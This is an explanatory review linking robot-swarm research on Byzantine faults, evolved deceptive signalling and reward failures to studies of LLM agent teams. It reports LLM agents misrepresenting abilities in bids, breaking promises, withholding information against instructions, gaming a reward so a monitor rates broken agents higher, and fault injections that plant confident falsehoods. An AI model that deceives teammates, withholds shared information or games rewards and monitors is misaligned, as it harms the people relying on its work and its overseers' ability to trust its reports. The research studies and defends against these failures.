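A robot that drives well can also mislead others. Computer scientists call a member of a network Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending false information. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a defence built for real robots. The researchers programmed the false reports themselves, so the robots that sent them hadn't evolved to deceive.

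Up to 24 small robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share of the floor was white. The correct answer was 25 percent, but some robots always reported zero. If nine of 24 robots did this, a plain average would be about 15.6 percent, which is 9.4 percentage points too low.

The defence makes robots pay for influence:

1. Every robot receives a basic allowance of tokens, at longer and longer intervals.
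2. Submitting an estimate costs 40 tokens.
3. Once there are as many new estimates as robots, a program discards those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest.
4. Robots whose estimates counted get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that the others lost.

If the program rejects three of 16 estimates, for example, the other 13 robots each gain about nine tokens. Robots that keep sending false data run out of tokens and can no longer submit estimates. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of, so the swarm needs no central computer to manage the tokens.

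When nine of 24 robots sent false data, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, both on real robots and in simulation. It stayed below 3 points in simulated swarms of up to 120 robots when a quarter of them sent false data. The swarm took longer to agree as more robots sent false data.

The published rule doesn't fully explain this success. Strobel and colleagues give the cut-off for rejection as a difference of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. With nine false reporters, the first average would be low enough for a report of zero to be accepted, so the rule must differ in some detail from this description. The measured error figures don't depend on the description, but it is less clear what produced them.

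Strobel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The defence fails if more than half the robots are Byzantine. A robot could also get around the program with a subtler attack, such as falsifying its reports only slightly. The swarm's membership was fixed, and if robots could join freely, one robot could pose as many. New records took at least 15 seconds to enter the blockchain, which is too slow for steering. The rule can also penalize honest robots. In one run, two of them sent poor early estimates and earned far fewer tokens than the rest.

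This defence also would not free a swarm anchored by a robot with dead motors, because that robot signals its true position, leaving no false report to reject.

### Faults put into LLM teams on purpose

Researchers have begun to test LLM teams in the same way, by introducing a fault and watching what the other agents do. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three teams by editing prompts, rewriting agents' replies or misdirecting messages. One fault was an instruction to accept everything from a certain teammate as absolute truth. Another replaced correct facts with plausible false ones and removed words such as "likely", which made the agent sound certain of its errors.

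The structure of the team mattered at least as much as the model. Teams that went back over their work neutralized more than 40 percent of the faults that ruined teams whose agents only passed work forward. More capable models reasoned better about errors but were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts, because they followed the bad instructions more strictly.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced faults into the messages between agents rather than into the agents themselves. In more than 29,000 runs with three models and three team structures, some messages never arrived, and others arrived incomplete or corrupted. Flat teams still completed 53 percent of their tasks, while sequential teams completed 3.3 percent and hierarchical teams 3.2 percent. An agent in a flat team could often get the information it needed by another route.

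This advantage came almost entirely from the last handoff, in which an agent passes its findings to the agent that checks them or makes the decision. When the fault affected an earlier instruction or a tool's output, the three structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Switching to a flat team fixed 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching the model fixed only 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

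The last handoff also gives the best available comparison between a silent agent and a wrong one. Flat teams succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the others when the message was missing, but only 41 to 42 points more often when it was corrupted. Since the other structures seldom succeeded at all, flat teams probably coped better with missing messages than with corrupted ones. An agent can easily notice that a message is missing and look elsewhere, but it can mistake a corrupted message for an answer.

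Wrong information is also more likely to do damage after the team has finished. If a team stops with an error, somebody can run it again, but a wrong result that looks finished may be used right away. Of the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, about 21 percent gave no immediate sign of a problem. For messages that arrived with some content missing, the figure was 76 percent.

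The poor result for hierarchies seems to conflict with an earlier experiment, but the two tested different structures and faults. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) reports that a hierarchical structure lost only 5.5 percent of its performance when an agent made deliberate errors, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent for two other structures. In that hierarchy, one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, so each could catch the other's mistakes. The faults were errors in an agent's replies, not messages lost on the way to the final decision. It is hard to judge how robust a hierarchy is without knowing which agents can check what.

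Checking can be added to any structure. In the same work, agents could challenge each other's output, and an added inspector reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these two methods recovered up to 96.4 percent of the errors made by faulty agents. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, teams could recover lost evidence only while they still had a route that the fault hadn't reached. An inspector that sees only the corrupted message has nothing to compare it with.

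Voting can fail in a similar way. Strobel and colleagues' program relies on honest robots making separate errors, so that their answers cluster around the truth. Copies of one language model may make the same mistake, and a rule that rejects outliers would then penalize the one agent that got the answer right.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, estimate how confident each agent is and give more weight to the votes of confident agents. Their teams stayed accurate on mathematical and safety questions with 85.7 percent of agents (six in seven) faulty, far beyond the blockchain's limit of one half. This is possible because a correct agent's confidence can provide information that a robot's reading of the floor alone doesn't. But the method should do worst against an agent that is both wrong and confident, since it would give that agent extra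 weight.

Someone also has to find the faulty agent and have the authority to remove it. *Aegis* provides 9,533 records of LLM teams, with the faulty agent labelled in each, to help developers build detectors. Authority becomes a problem when the agents belong to different owners because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an organization can then no longer control every agent its own agents deal with. Strobel and colleagues met a similar problem when they considered swarms that robots from different owners could join.

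### Half-broken robots and wrong agents

Robots become anchored and LLM agents are misled because healthy members of both groups rely on a signal that shows a teammate is active but not whether it can do its job. The remedies are also similar, since both stop healthy members from relying on the faulty member's own signal. A robot can pause to check whether its neighbour is really moving, and an agent in a flat team can check a claim against another source. It is still unclear whether the remedies work for the same reason, because the robot tests measured movement and the LLM tests measured completed tasks.

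The finding that a dead robot does little harm to its swarm doesn't carry over to many LLM teams. Any other robot can take the dead one's place, but LLM agents often have separate roles. If the only agent with the evidence goes silent, no agent downstream can replace it. In sequential teams, a missing message at the last handoff was therefore about as damaging as a wrong one. The robot finding applies only to LLM teams whose members are interchangeable, such as several agents that answer the same question and vote.

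Researchers in distributed computing had already quantified how much harder it is to tolerate false information than silence. Under standard assumptions, a network that has to agree despite f members that may crash needs at least 2f + 1 members. If those f members may instead send anything, and nobody can prove who sent what, it needs at least 3f + 1. Tolerating two faulty members therefore takes five members in the first case and seven in the second. In the robot trials, a member that sent only true information still brought the group to a halt, a case this theory doesn't treat separately.

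## Robots that evolved to mislead each other

Strobel and colleagues had to program their robots to send false data. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes groups of robots that evolved misleading signals, although nobody had programmed any signals.

Ten simulated robots searched a square arena, three metres on each side, for food. A food source stood near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell the two apart only by driving onto the disc of paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each trial lasted one minute.

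Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. The light had no set meaning, and using it carried no penalty. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and those already there sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that led others to the food risked losing its own place.

The controller was a small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for its light. Its 30 connection weights made up the robot's genome and started out random.

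### Four ways to breed a colony

Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of 100 colonies, each with ten robots, for 500 generations and varied two conditions. The first was relatedness, the genetic similarity of robots in the same colony. Each colony contained either ten clones (relatedness 1) or ten robots drawn at random from the new generation (relatedness 0). The second was the level of selection, whether controllers were selected on their own score or their colony's. Under individual selection, the 200 best of the 1,000 robots became parents. Under colony selection, the parents were all 200 robots in the 20 best colonies, including any that foraged badly.

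Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times from new random genomes. They also ran every combination with the blue lights disabled, as a control.

| Colony members | Parents chosen by | Score without lights | Effect of having lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony score | Highest | Higher score |
| Clones | Own score | Intermediate | Higher score |
| Unrelated | Colony score | Lowest | Higher score |
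| Unrelated | Own score | Intermediate | Lower score |

In the last combination, robots in all 20 runs tended to light up when far from the food, and their colonies scored significantly lower than colonies without lights. Robots could earn points only at the food, so a loophole in the scoring doesn't explain this. Each robot was competing with its neighbours for those points and could use its light to influence where its neighbours went.

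The biologist William Hamilton had published the theory behind this result in 1964. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, state his rule as

rb − c > 0,

where c is what a helpful act costs the helper, b is what the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. The behaviour spreads when the inequality holds. Suppose a light at the food brings another robot 30 points and costs the signaller 10 through crowding. The rule then favours lighting up if r is above 1/3. At r = 0, it favours staying dark whenever signalling has any cost. A biologist could therefore have predicted that unrelated robots would not advertise food. It is harder to see why the other robots kept responding to their lights.

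### Why the others kept following the light

Floreano and colleagues measured attraction by placing a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary, lit robot and checking whether it had moved closer after half a second. In 17 of the 20 runs, unrelated robots were still attracted to blue light on average after 500 generations of individual selection. If the light was misleading, selection should have favoured robots that ignored or avoided it.

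Their proposed explanation depends on the order in which the behaviours evolved:

1. At first, robots drive and flash at random, so blue light carries no information.
2. They evolve to find the food and stay there. They still flash at random, but because many of them are now at the food, that is where most of the blue light is.
3. Robots that drive towards blue light find the food sooner, so attraction to it spreads.
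4. A lit robot at the food now draws competitors. Robots that go dark there, and light up elsewhere, have more room to feed.

Deception could evolve only because the light had first been a useful guide. In a separate experiment, Floreano and colleagues forced robots to flash at random throughout, and attraction to blue light evolved as this explanation predicts. In the main experiment, attraction fell significantly over the last 200 generations, so the figure of 17 out of 20 describes the robots at generation 500 and might not hold permanently.

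### Why the robots never went completely dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked the process generation by generation. They used the same arena, with unrelated robots and individual selection, and measured how much the blue light revealed about the food's location.

Each robot's camera image had four quadrants. Mitri and colleagues ranked the quadrants by the amount of blue light in them and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest, the second brightest and so on. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

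H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is at most ln 4, or 1.39. Their information index is (1.39 − H)/1.39. It is 0 if the light says nothing about the food's direction and 1 if it reveals it completely.

When the robots' use of their lights could evolve, the index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would have that value if the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent expected by chance, and equally often in each of the other three. The robots then began to conceal the food's location. Information fell steeply until generation 46, and after generation 52, the robots were much less likely to light up at the food than at the poison.

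Some robots continued to light up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never did so, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. On average, robots were still slightly attracted to blue light, although about a third avoided it.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between signallers and receivers. When other robots are strongly attracted to blue light, a robot that lights up at the food loses feeding time. As more robots stop lighting up there, the light becomes less informative and the others respond to it less. Signallers then lose little feeding time, so selection no longer removes the remaining ones, and mutation keeps producing more.

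The evidence for this feedback is suggestive. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250, the average frequency of lighting up near the food fell from 12 to 8 percent, so mutation accounted for part of the signalling. But the robots were no less attracted to the light, because they also foraged better and gathered more densely at the food, which made up for the less frequent signals.

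By a rough calculation, robots at the food can reveal its location even if they are seldom lit. Suppose eight robots at the food are each lit 12 percent of the time and two robots elsewhere are each lit half the time. On average, about one robot is lit in each area, but the food disc covers only 2.4 percent of the arena, so blue light is about 40 times as concentrated there. On these assumptions, following the light would still lead to food more often than not, and "hiding" would describe the robots' behaviour better than "lying".

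The lights still did some harm. Mitri, Floreano and Keller compared robots that could see blue light with robots that were blind to it in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*. Among unrelated robots, those that could see it scored significantly lower. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about the food as robots evolved to hide it. That can't be the whole explanation, because blind robots never had the information either. The sighted robots probably lost time following lit robots to places without food, especially early in each trial, when few robots had found any.

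### Honest signals and their price

In the 2007 experiment, either relatedness or colony selection alone was enough for robots to benefit from having lights. Later work by Mitri and colleagues tested relatedness in finer steps, with 30 runs at each of five levels, using groups of eight robots and individual selection. As relatedness rose, the robots' signals became more reliable and their scores improved. Relatedness made no significant difference to the scores of blind robots, so the improvement came from communication.

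Groups of seven clones and one unrelated robot, a relatedness of 0.75, did as well as groups of eight clones.

Other experiments also found an effect of relatedness. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots paired with clones evolved to help their partners, while those paired with unrelated robots helped less often than they would have by chance. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that honest signalling also broke down in bacteria when relatedness was lower.

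Colony selection alone is a less attractive remedy. In the controls without lights, unrelated robots under colony selection scored lowest, significantly below unrelated robots selected individually. Floreano and colleagues attribute the differences between the controls to how efficiently selection worked.

This may be because selecting whole colonies is weaker than selecting individuals when teammates have different genomes. Suppose robots' scores follow a bell curve and don't depend on their teammates. The best fifth of individual robots then average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The average scores of colonies of ten random robots vary less, by a factor of √10, so robots in the best fifth of colonies average only 0.44 standard deviations above the mean. Selection is less than a third as strong because good foragers in bad colonies are lost and bad foragers in good colonies become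 parents. Clones avoid this problem because the score of a colony of ten clones combines ten measurements of the same genome, which helps to explain why clones under colony selection did best.

A group reward in reinforcement learning also makes it hard to credit the right robots. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* that calculating each robot's contribution exactly requires considering every possible subset of the group. Ten robots have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. Giving every robot the same controller avoids the calculation, but a central computer has to select and distribute that controller, so swarms that keep learning on their own after deployment can't use this approach. Identical controllers also make robots more likely to jam in a corridor.

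### Signals that a colony cannot abandon

Even clones under colony selection, which had no conflict of interest, didn't always evolve the best way to communicate. In 12 of their 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both systems were honest, but colonies that signalled poison averaged 197 points, 24 percent less than the 260 averaged by colonies that signalled food.

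A robot at the food can signal for as long as it feeds, and its blue light stays visible even when feeding robots block the food's red light. A robot has to drive onto the poison and lose points before it can warn others about it.

During the last 200 generations, none of the eight poison-signalling populations switched to the better system. The reason is that a signal works only in combination with the right response:

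| | Robots approach blue light | Robots avoid blue light |
|---|---|---|
| Lit at the food | Others find the food | Others stay away from the food |
| Lit at the poison | Others drive to the poison | Others stay away from the poison |

To move from the bottom right of the table to the top left, a population has to change both where its robots light up and how they respond. Either change alone makes the colony worse off, so selection removes it. Different connection weights control the two behaviours, so the right mutations would have to occur together.

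Full cooperation made signals more consistent, but it also made a poor convention harder to leave. Clones under colony selection, which had both remedies, lit up 82 percent of the time when they detected poison. With only one remedy, the rate was 18 percent for clones selected individually and 24 percent for unrelated robots under colony selection. Three populations of the individually selected clones and one of the unrelated robots switched to signalling food. Four cases are few, but they fit the explanation, since a population loses less by abandoning a signal it seldom uses.

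*To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* found a similar trap in a different task. Simulated robots could hunt hares or cooperate to hunt stags, which were worth more. In populations that started by hunting hares, pairing every robot with its own clone led to the cooperative strategy in only four of 30 runs. Relatedness helps robots with a common interest cooperate, but it doesn't ensure they find the best way to do so.

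### LLM agents that compete

The robots started with random networks, but an LLM agent's misleading message may come from its training or its prompt as well as from competition.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with LLM agents that bid against each other for contracts and could misrepresent their abilities. Before adapting to the competition, the agents deceived in more than 84 percent of single-round bids. According to a summary of the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), agents that reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions developed deceptive strategies that won more contracts. Competition therefore strengthened an existing tendency. Each agent also revised itself, whereas the robot experiments relied on selection among a population.

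*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested LLM agents that made public promises before choosing their moves in a game. The agents often broke these promises when doing so raised their own payoff, and most models didn't recognize that they were doing it. The robots also misled each other without any plan to deceive. The resemblance is only in behaviour, since the experiment didn't breed agents for their scores.

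Among LLM agents, the failure with the most similar cause comes from reinforcement learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs initially tended to cooperate in two-player social dilemmas, games in which each player's own interest conflicts with the group's. Standard reinforcement learning made them opportunistic. Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how the other player learns, produced higher joint payoffs and agents that greedy opponents couldn't easily exploit. As with the robots, optimizing each agent for its own return harmed the group, and changing the training objective helped. But these experiments measured exploitation in general, not whether agents had learned to send misleading signals.

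Selection can also act on LLM agents through their users. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write either selfish or group-minded strategies for repeated games. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff was low.

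In one of the games, a player who contributes to a common fund gives up 1 point, and the game doubles the contribution and divides it equally among all n players. The contributor gets back 2/n points, which is 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributors therefore lose more in larger groups, although the group as a whole gains 1 point whatever its size.

Competition can favour cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When these strategies competed in an evolving population, cooperative ones had the advantage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Players in this game can punish a partner who defects,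 whereas those in the experiments of Willis and colleagues saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a defector.

### LLM agents that share a goal

If self-interest were the only cause, agents with a common goal would share information freely. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of one model. Each agent had tasks that required information held by others. Sending information was free, and the sender kept its copy. Every agent was prompted to maximize the whole group's revenue.

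With ideal play, a team completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro teams reached 79 percent of that and Claude Sonnet 4 teams 65 percent, but teams of OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent. When the software answered every request automatically, o3 teams reached 95 percent, so the model could do the rest of the work. In their private reasoning, o3 agents often described information as a bargaining chip or planned to hold it back.

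The same experiment tested the opposite case, in which the software made every request and the agents only had to answer. Yadav and colleagues interpret low scores in this case as a refusal to cooperate. That interpretation is less convincing for o3-mini, whose score fell from 50 to 17 percent even though it had truthfully answered 95 percent of requests in the normal game. The large number of automatic requests may have changed the agents' behaviour or overwhelmed them. For o3, the private reasoning gives separate evidence of deliberate withholding.

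The robots hid food because sharing it left them less time to feed. The o3 agents would have lost nothing by sharing the information they withheld, so Hamilton's rule doesn't explain their failure. It seems to come from the model's tendency to treat an exchange as a negotiation, regardless of its instructions. All the models in this test are from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

The most effective remedy for o3 was also the reverse of the one for the robots, whose individual rewards were replaced with a group reward. Yadav and colleagues gave each sender a bonus of 10 percent of a task's value for every piece of information it shared, and output from o3 teams nearly tripled, to about half of the ideal. Telling the agents that they shared a goal had not been enough, but a prompt that spelled out the procedure (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready)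 raised output by 83 percent.

### Whether copies of one model are relatives

Relatedness, in the sense that matters for selection, depends on the inherited traits that differ within the population. Floreano's "unrelated" robots had identical bodies, sensors and network layouts. They differed only in 30 connection weights, but those differences were enough to put them in competition. So a team of copies of one model may not be related in this sense, even though it looks like a colony of clones.

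For LLM agents, the prompt may be the part that varies. Pilgrim and colleagues ran markets of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. Every round, each agent earned 100 units for answering an arithmetic problem. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, accuracy didn't affect pay, but each token of output cost one unit. New agents, given rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt.

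After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 percent in the first market and fallen from 37 to 10 percent in the token market. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they couldn't have planned this. When prompts were rewritten without selection, accuracy rose to 67 percent, but the change was not statistically significant over ten runs. Selection therefore caused the collapse in the token market, and sharing the same weights did not prevent it. This experiment doesn't demonstrate deception, since the agents sent each other no messages.

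Agents can have different goals even if they don't evolve. Two copies of a model that negotiate for a buyer and a seller have the same weights but opposite instructions. Copies can also share a tendency not to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that rates of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A team of GPT-5 Nano copies would be very similar and mostly uncooperative.

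Similarity could still promote cooperation if the agents know about it and reason accordingly. Suppose cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s because the two think alike, and otherwise sticks to what it would have done anyway, cooperating pays when

2s − 1 > 0,

or when s is above 1/2. This is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. But evolution can favour helping relatives without any reasoning, whereas an LLM agent has to treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Philosophers disagree about whether it should.

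In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 percent. Six always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, and their switch to cooperation was complete somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even against a supposedly identical player. In their reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff rather than by concern for the group. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, and most swarms and many LLM teams have more than two members.

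Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, and so carried no information. An agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar, much as a robot could draw others away from food by lighting up far from it, because in both cases the receiver responds to a signal without checking whether it is still informative.

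Telling agents that they are playing against themselves has less consistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two players could each put up to ten points a round into a common pot. A player got back 0.8 points for each point it contributed, or 1.6 if the other player always matched it. Models told to value the common good mostly contributed less when told they were playing against themselves, while models given selfish instructions mostly contributed more. Rewording the prompts weakened or reversed some of these effects. In a further test with four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4 agents with group-minded instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told they were copies, while GPT-4o showed no significant change.

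Tests that use only copies of the same agent can also make cooperation look more robust than it is. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Most models gave roughly their fair share even when there was no risk of loss. Among copies, this fixed behavior can produce the same results as adjusting contributions to the risk, and the difference may appear only when an agent interacts with others that behave differently.

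None of these LLM experiments varies both relatedness and level of selection, as Floreano and colleagues did. A direct counterpart would give the agents in each team either identical or mixed prompts, let them send each other messages, and copy the prompts of either the best agents or the best teams. If prompts matter as robot genomes did, misleading messages should be most common in mixed teams when the best agents' prompts are copied, even if every agent runs on the same model.

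## Groups that earn the reward without doing the task

The robots that hid food from each other still had to reach it themselves to score. In other experiments, groups earned points without doing the job the points were meant to reward, or settled into behavior that earned only a few points when many more were available. These failures can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

To tell the causes apart, it helps to compare the group's score with what the desired behaviour would have scored. If the desired behaviour would have scored no better, the score leaves out something the designer wanted. If it would have scored much better, the score may be fine, but the search got stuck before finding that behaviour. Sometimes the search gets stuck because the members share one reward, which doesn't show what each contributed, and one member stops contributing.

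### Scores that leave something out

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, in which computer evolution surprised the people running it. In many of them, the fitness function captured only part of the goal. For example, Karl Sims hoped simulated creatures would evolve to walk, so he scored them by their average speed over the ground. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

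Most of the anecdotes concern a single creature or program. In one exception, the video game NERO, players put up walls so that groups of simulated robots would evolve to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved to wiggle up the walls instead. They were exploiting a bug in the game, which any of them could have done alone, so this wasn't a collective failure. An anecdote about a program for repairing software comes closer. The program scored its candidates by comparing their output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others.

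Robot groups provide clearer cases, including two described earlier. PRIMAL's robots stopped on their goals and blocked each other, and Shtossel and Kaminka's foragers could gain by making a neighbour lose time. In both cases, a robot's reward left out most of the harm it did to others, and adding a term for that harm helped.

A score can also leave out the task entirely. Kaiser and Hamann evolved swarms whose only score was how accurately each robot predicted its own next sensor readings, to see what behaviours would emerge. A common objection to such scores, called the "dark-room problem", is that the easiest way to predict accurately is to stay in a dark room where nothing changes.

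Kaiser and Hamann's simulated swarms could have scored well with very little organization. Each of the 100 robots sensed whether 14 nearby grid cells were occupied. On the largest grid, 30 cells by 30, robots scattered at random could be right about 89 percent of the time by always predicting "empty". In the dark-room problem, an agent predicts well by staying where little changes. Kaiser and Hamann argue that swarms have some protection from this because the robots are part of each other's surroundings, which can lead to more active behaviour.

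A similar problem has appeared in the training of single LLM agents. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that when agents received frequent rewards for their predictions, the rate at which they repeated their previous action rose from 21 to 93 percent, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Only 0.5 percent of their actions were invalid, fewer than for agents that were working properly, so a monitor that looked for invalid actions would have rated the broken agents higher.

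### Five robots and one charging station

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, studied a task in which the score was reasonable but evolution often got stuck. Five simulated robots with identical controllers shared an arena with one charging station, which had room for one robot. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy. It used 5 units a second at rest and 10 at full speed, and gained 100 a second while charging. A run lasted 250 seconds, but even a robot that never moved would run out of energy after 200 seconds.

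There was more than enough charging time for all five robots. A robot that drove at full speed whenever it wasn't charging needed about 15 seconds at the station, so the five together needed about 75 seconds.

The fitness function was

0.9 × (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 × (average energy, as a share of capacity).

Gomes and colleagues included energy because a random controller almost never kept a robot alive to the end, and survival alone would have given evolution nothing to select. The formula gives roughly these scores:

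| Behaviour | Survivors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All drive at full speed and never charge | 0 | 0.02 |
| All sit still | 0 | 0.04 |
| One stays on the charger, the others sit still | 1 | 0.23 |
| All share the charger | 5 | up to about 0.98 |

In 10 of 30 evolutionary runs, the best score came close to the maximum. In another 10, evolution never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. Gomes and colleagues saw two patterns in the low-scoring runs. In one, the robots hardly moved until they ran out of energy. In the other, the first robot to find the charger stayed there until the end, and the other four died.

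The second controller is a collective failure in the strict sense, because a robot using it alone would find the charger, stay there and survive. A robot using the first controller would fail even when tested alone.

Sitting still doubles the score of a group that never finds the charger, but it also makes finding the charger less likely. Evolution can get stuck in a similar way when one robot occupies the charger. To share it, that robot has to leave when another approaches and return before its own energy runs out. If a mutation makes it leave but not return in time, the group may lose its only survivor. Researchers call such a fitness function deceptive, meaning that small improvements lead away from the best solution, not that the robots mislead each other.

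### Searching for new behaviour instead of better behaviour

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search as a way round this problem. It ignores the fitness score when choosing parents and selects the controllers whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already seen. A few numbers describe each behaviour x, and its novelty is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

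ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour in the current population or in an archive of earlier ones. Gomes and colleagues set k to 15.

The most successful version measured a group's behaviour by two numbers, the share of robots that survived and the average energy of the survivors. It favoured controllers whose behaviour was new, so an unsuccessful behaviour became less likely to be selected as it became more common. When most controllers make robots sit still, a controller that keeps one robot on the charger is new and gets selected. Once many controllers do that, one that keeps two robots alive has the advantage.

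This version consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive, and it scored significantly higher than fitness-based evolution. But the search still had a goal in effect, because one of its two numbers was the survival rate, which made up 90 percent of the fitness function. A search for every possible survival rate will eventually look for controllers that keep all five robots alive.

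Novelty search did much worse when Gomes and colleagues added two more numbers to the description of behaviour, the robots' average speed and their distance from the charger. It could then keep finding new ways for the robots to move before they died, and at most one robot survived in almost all the behaviours it explored. Two methods fixed this by bringing back the fitness score. One selected for novelty only among controllers above a slowly rising fitness threshold, and the other combined novelty and fitness with weights of 75 and 25 percent. Both clearly beat pure novelty search with the four numbers, and did about as well as pure novelty search with the original two.

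Novelty search also had little advantage when the fitness function wasn't deceptive. In a second task, seven robots had to gather in one place, and their score depended on their average distance from the group's centre at the end. Fitness-based evolution found the most effective strategy in 29 of 30 runs, and novelty search matched its final scores but didn't beat them. Novelty search improved faster at first and found different solutions, including some in which the robots went to the walls before gathering. Fitness-based evolution missed those, probably because going to the walls spreads the robots out, which lowers the score.

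Since then, researchers have developed quality-diversity algorithms, which build a collection of behaviours that differ from one another and perform well. Kaiser and Hamann cite work that used one to evolve self-assembling swarms. Gomes and colleagues tested their controllers only in simulation, so their results don't cover any loss of performance on real robots.

### An orchestrator that works alone

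LLM training can get stuck in a similar way. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to create subagents and assign them tasks. The Kimi team says that this model, the orchestrator, can direct up to 100 subagents, and that a common failure in training is "serial collapse", in which it does everything through a single agent although it could run many in parallel.

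The team attributes the difficulty to feedback that is late, sparse and changeable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) suggests another reason. If an orchestrator decides not to create a subagent, its records don't show what the subagent would have done. An orchestrator that always works alone therefore can't learn from its own runs that a team would have done better, just as robots that sit still never find the charger.

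Moonshot's remedy is an extra reward for parallel work early in training. It trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed, so the orchestrator doesn't have to adjust to subagents that are changing too.

An orchestrator could earn such a bonus by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the amount of parallel work was a poor guide to its benefit. Of the models tested, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, had the highest "parallelism gain". The benchmark defines this as the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. This measure also counts useless work. If one agent finishes a job in ten minutes and a useless second agent runs beside it for the same ten minutes, the gain is 2.

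### The lazy agent

The robots at the charging station all ran the same controller. When two learners can instead develop different behaviours but share one reward, one of them may learn to do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They illustrate it with two footballers whose reward is the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the team usually does worse when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

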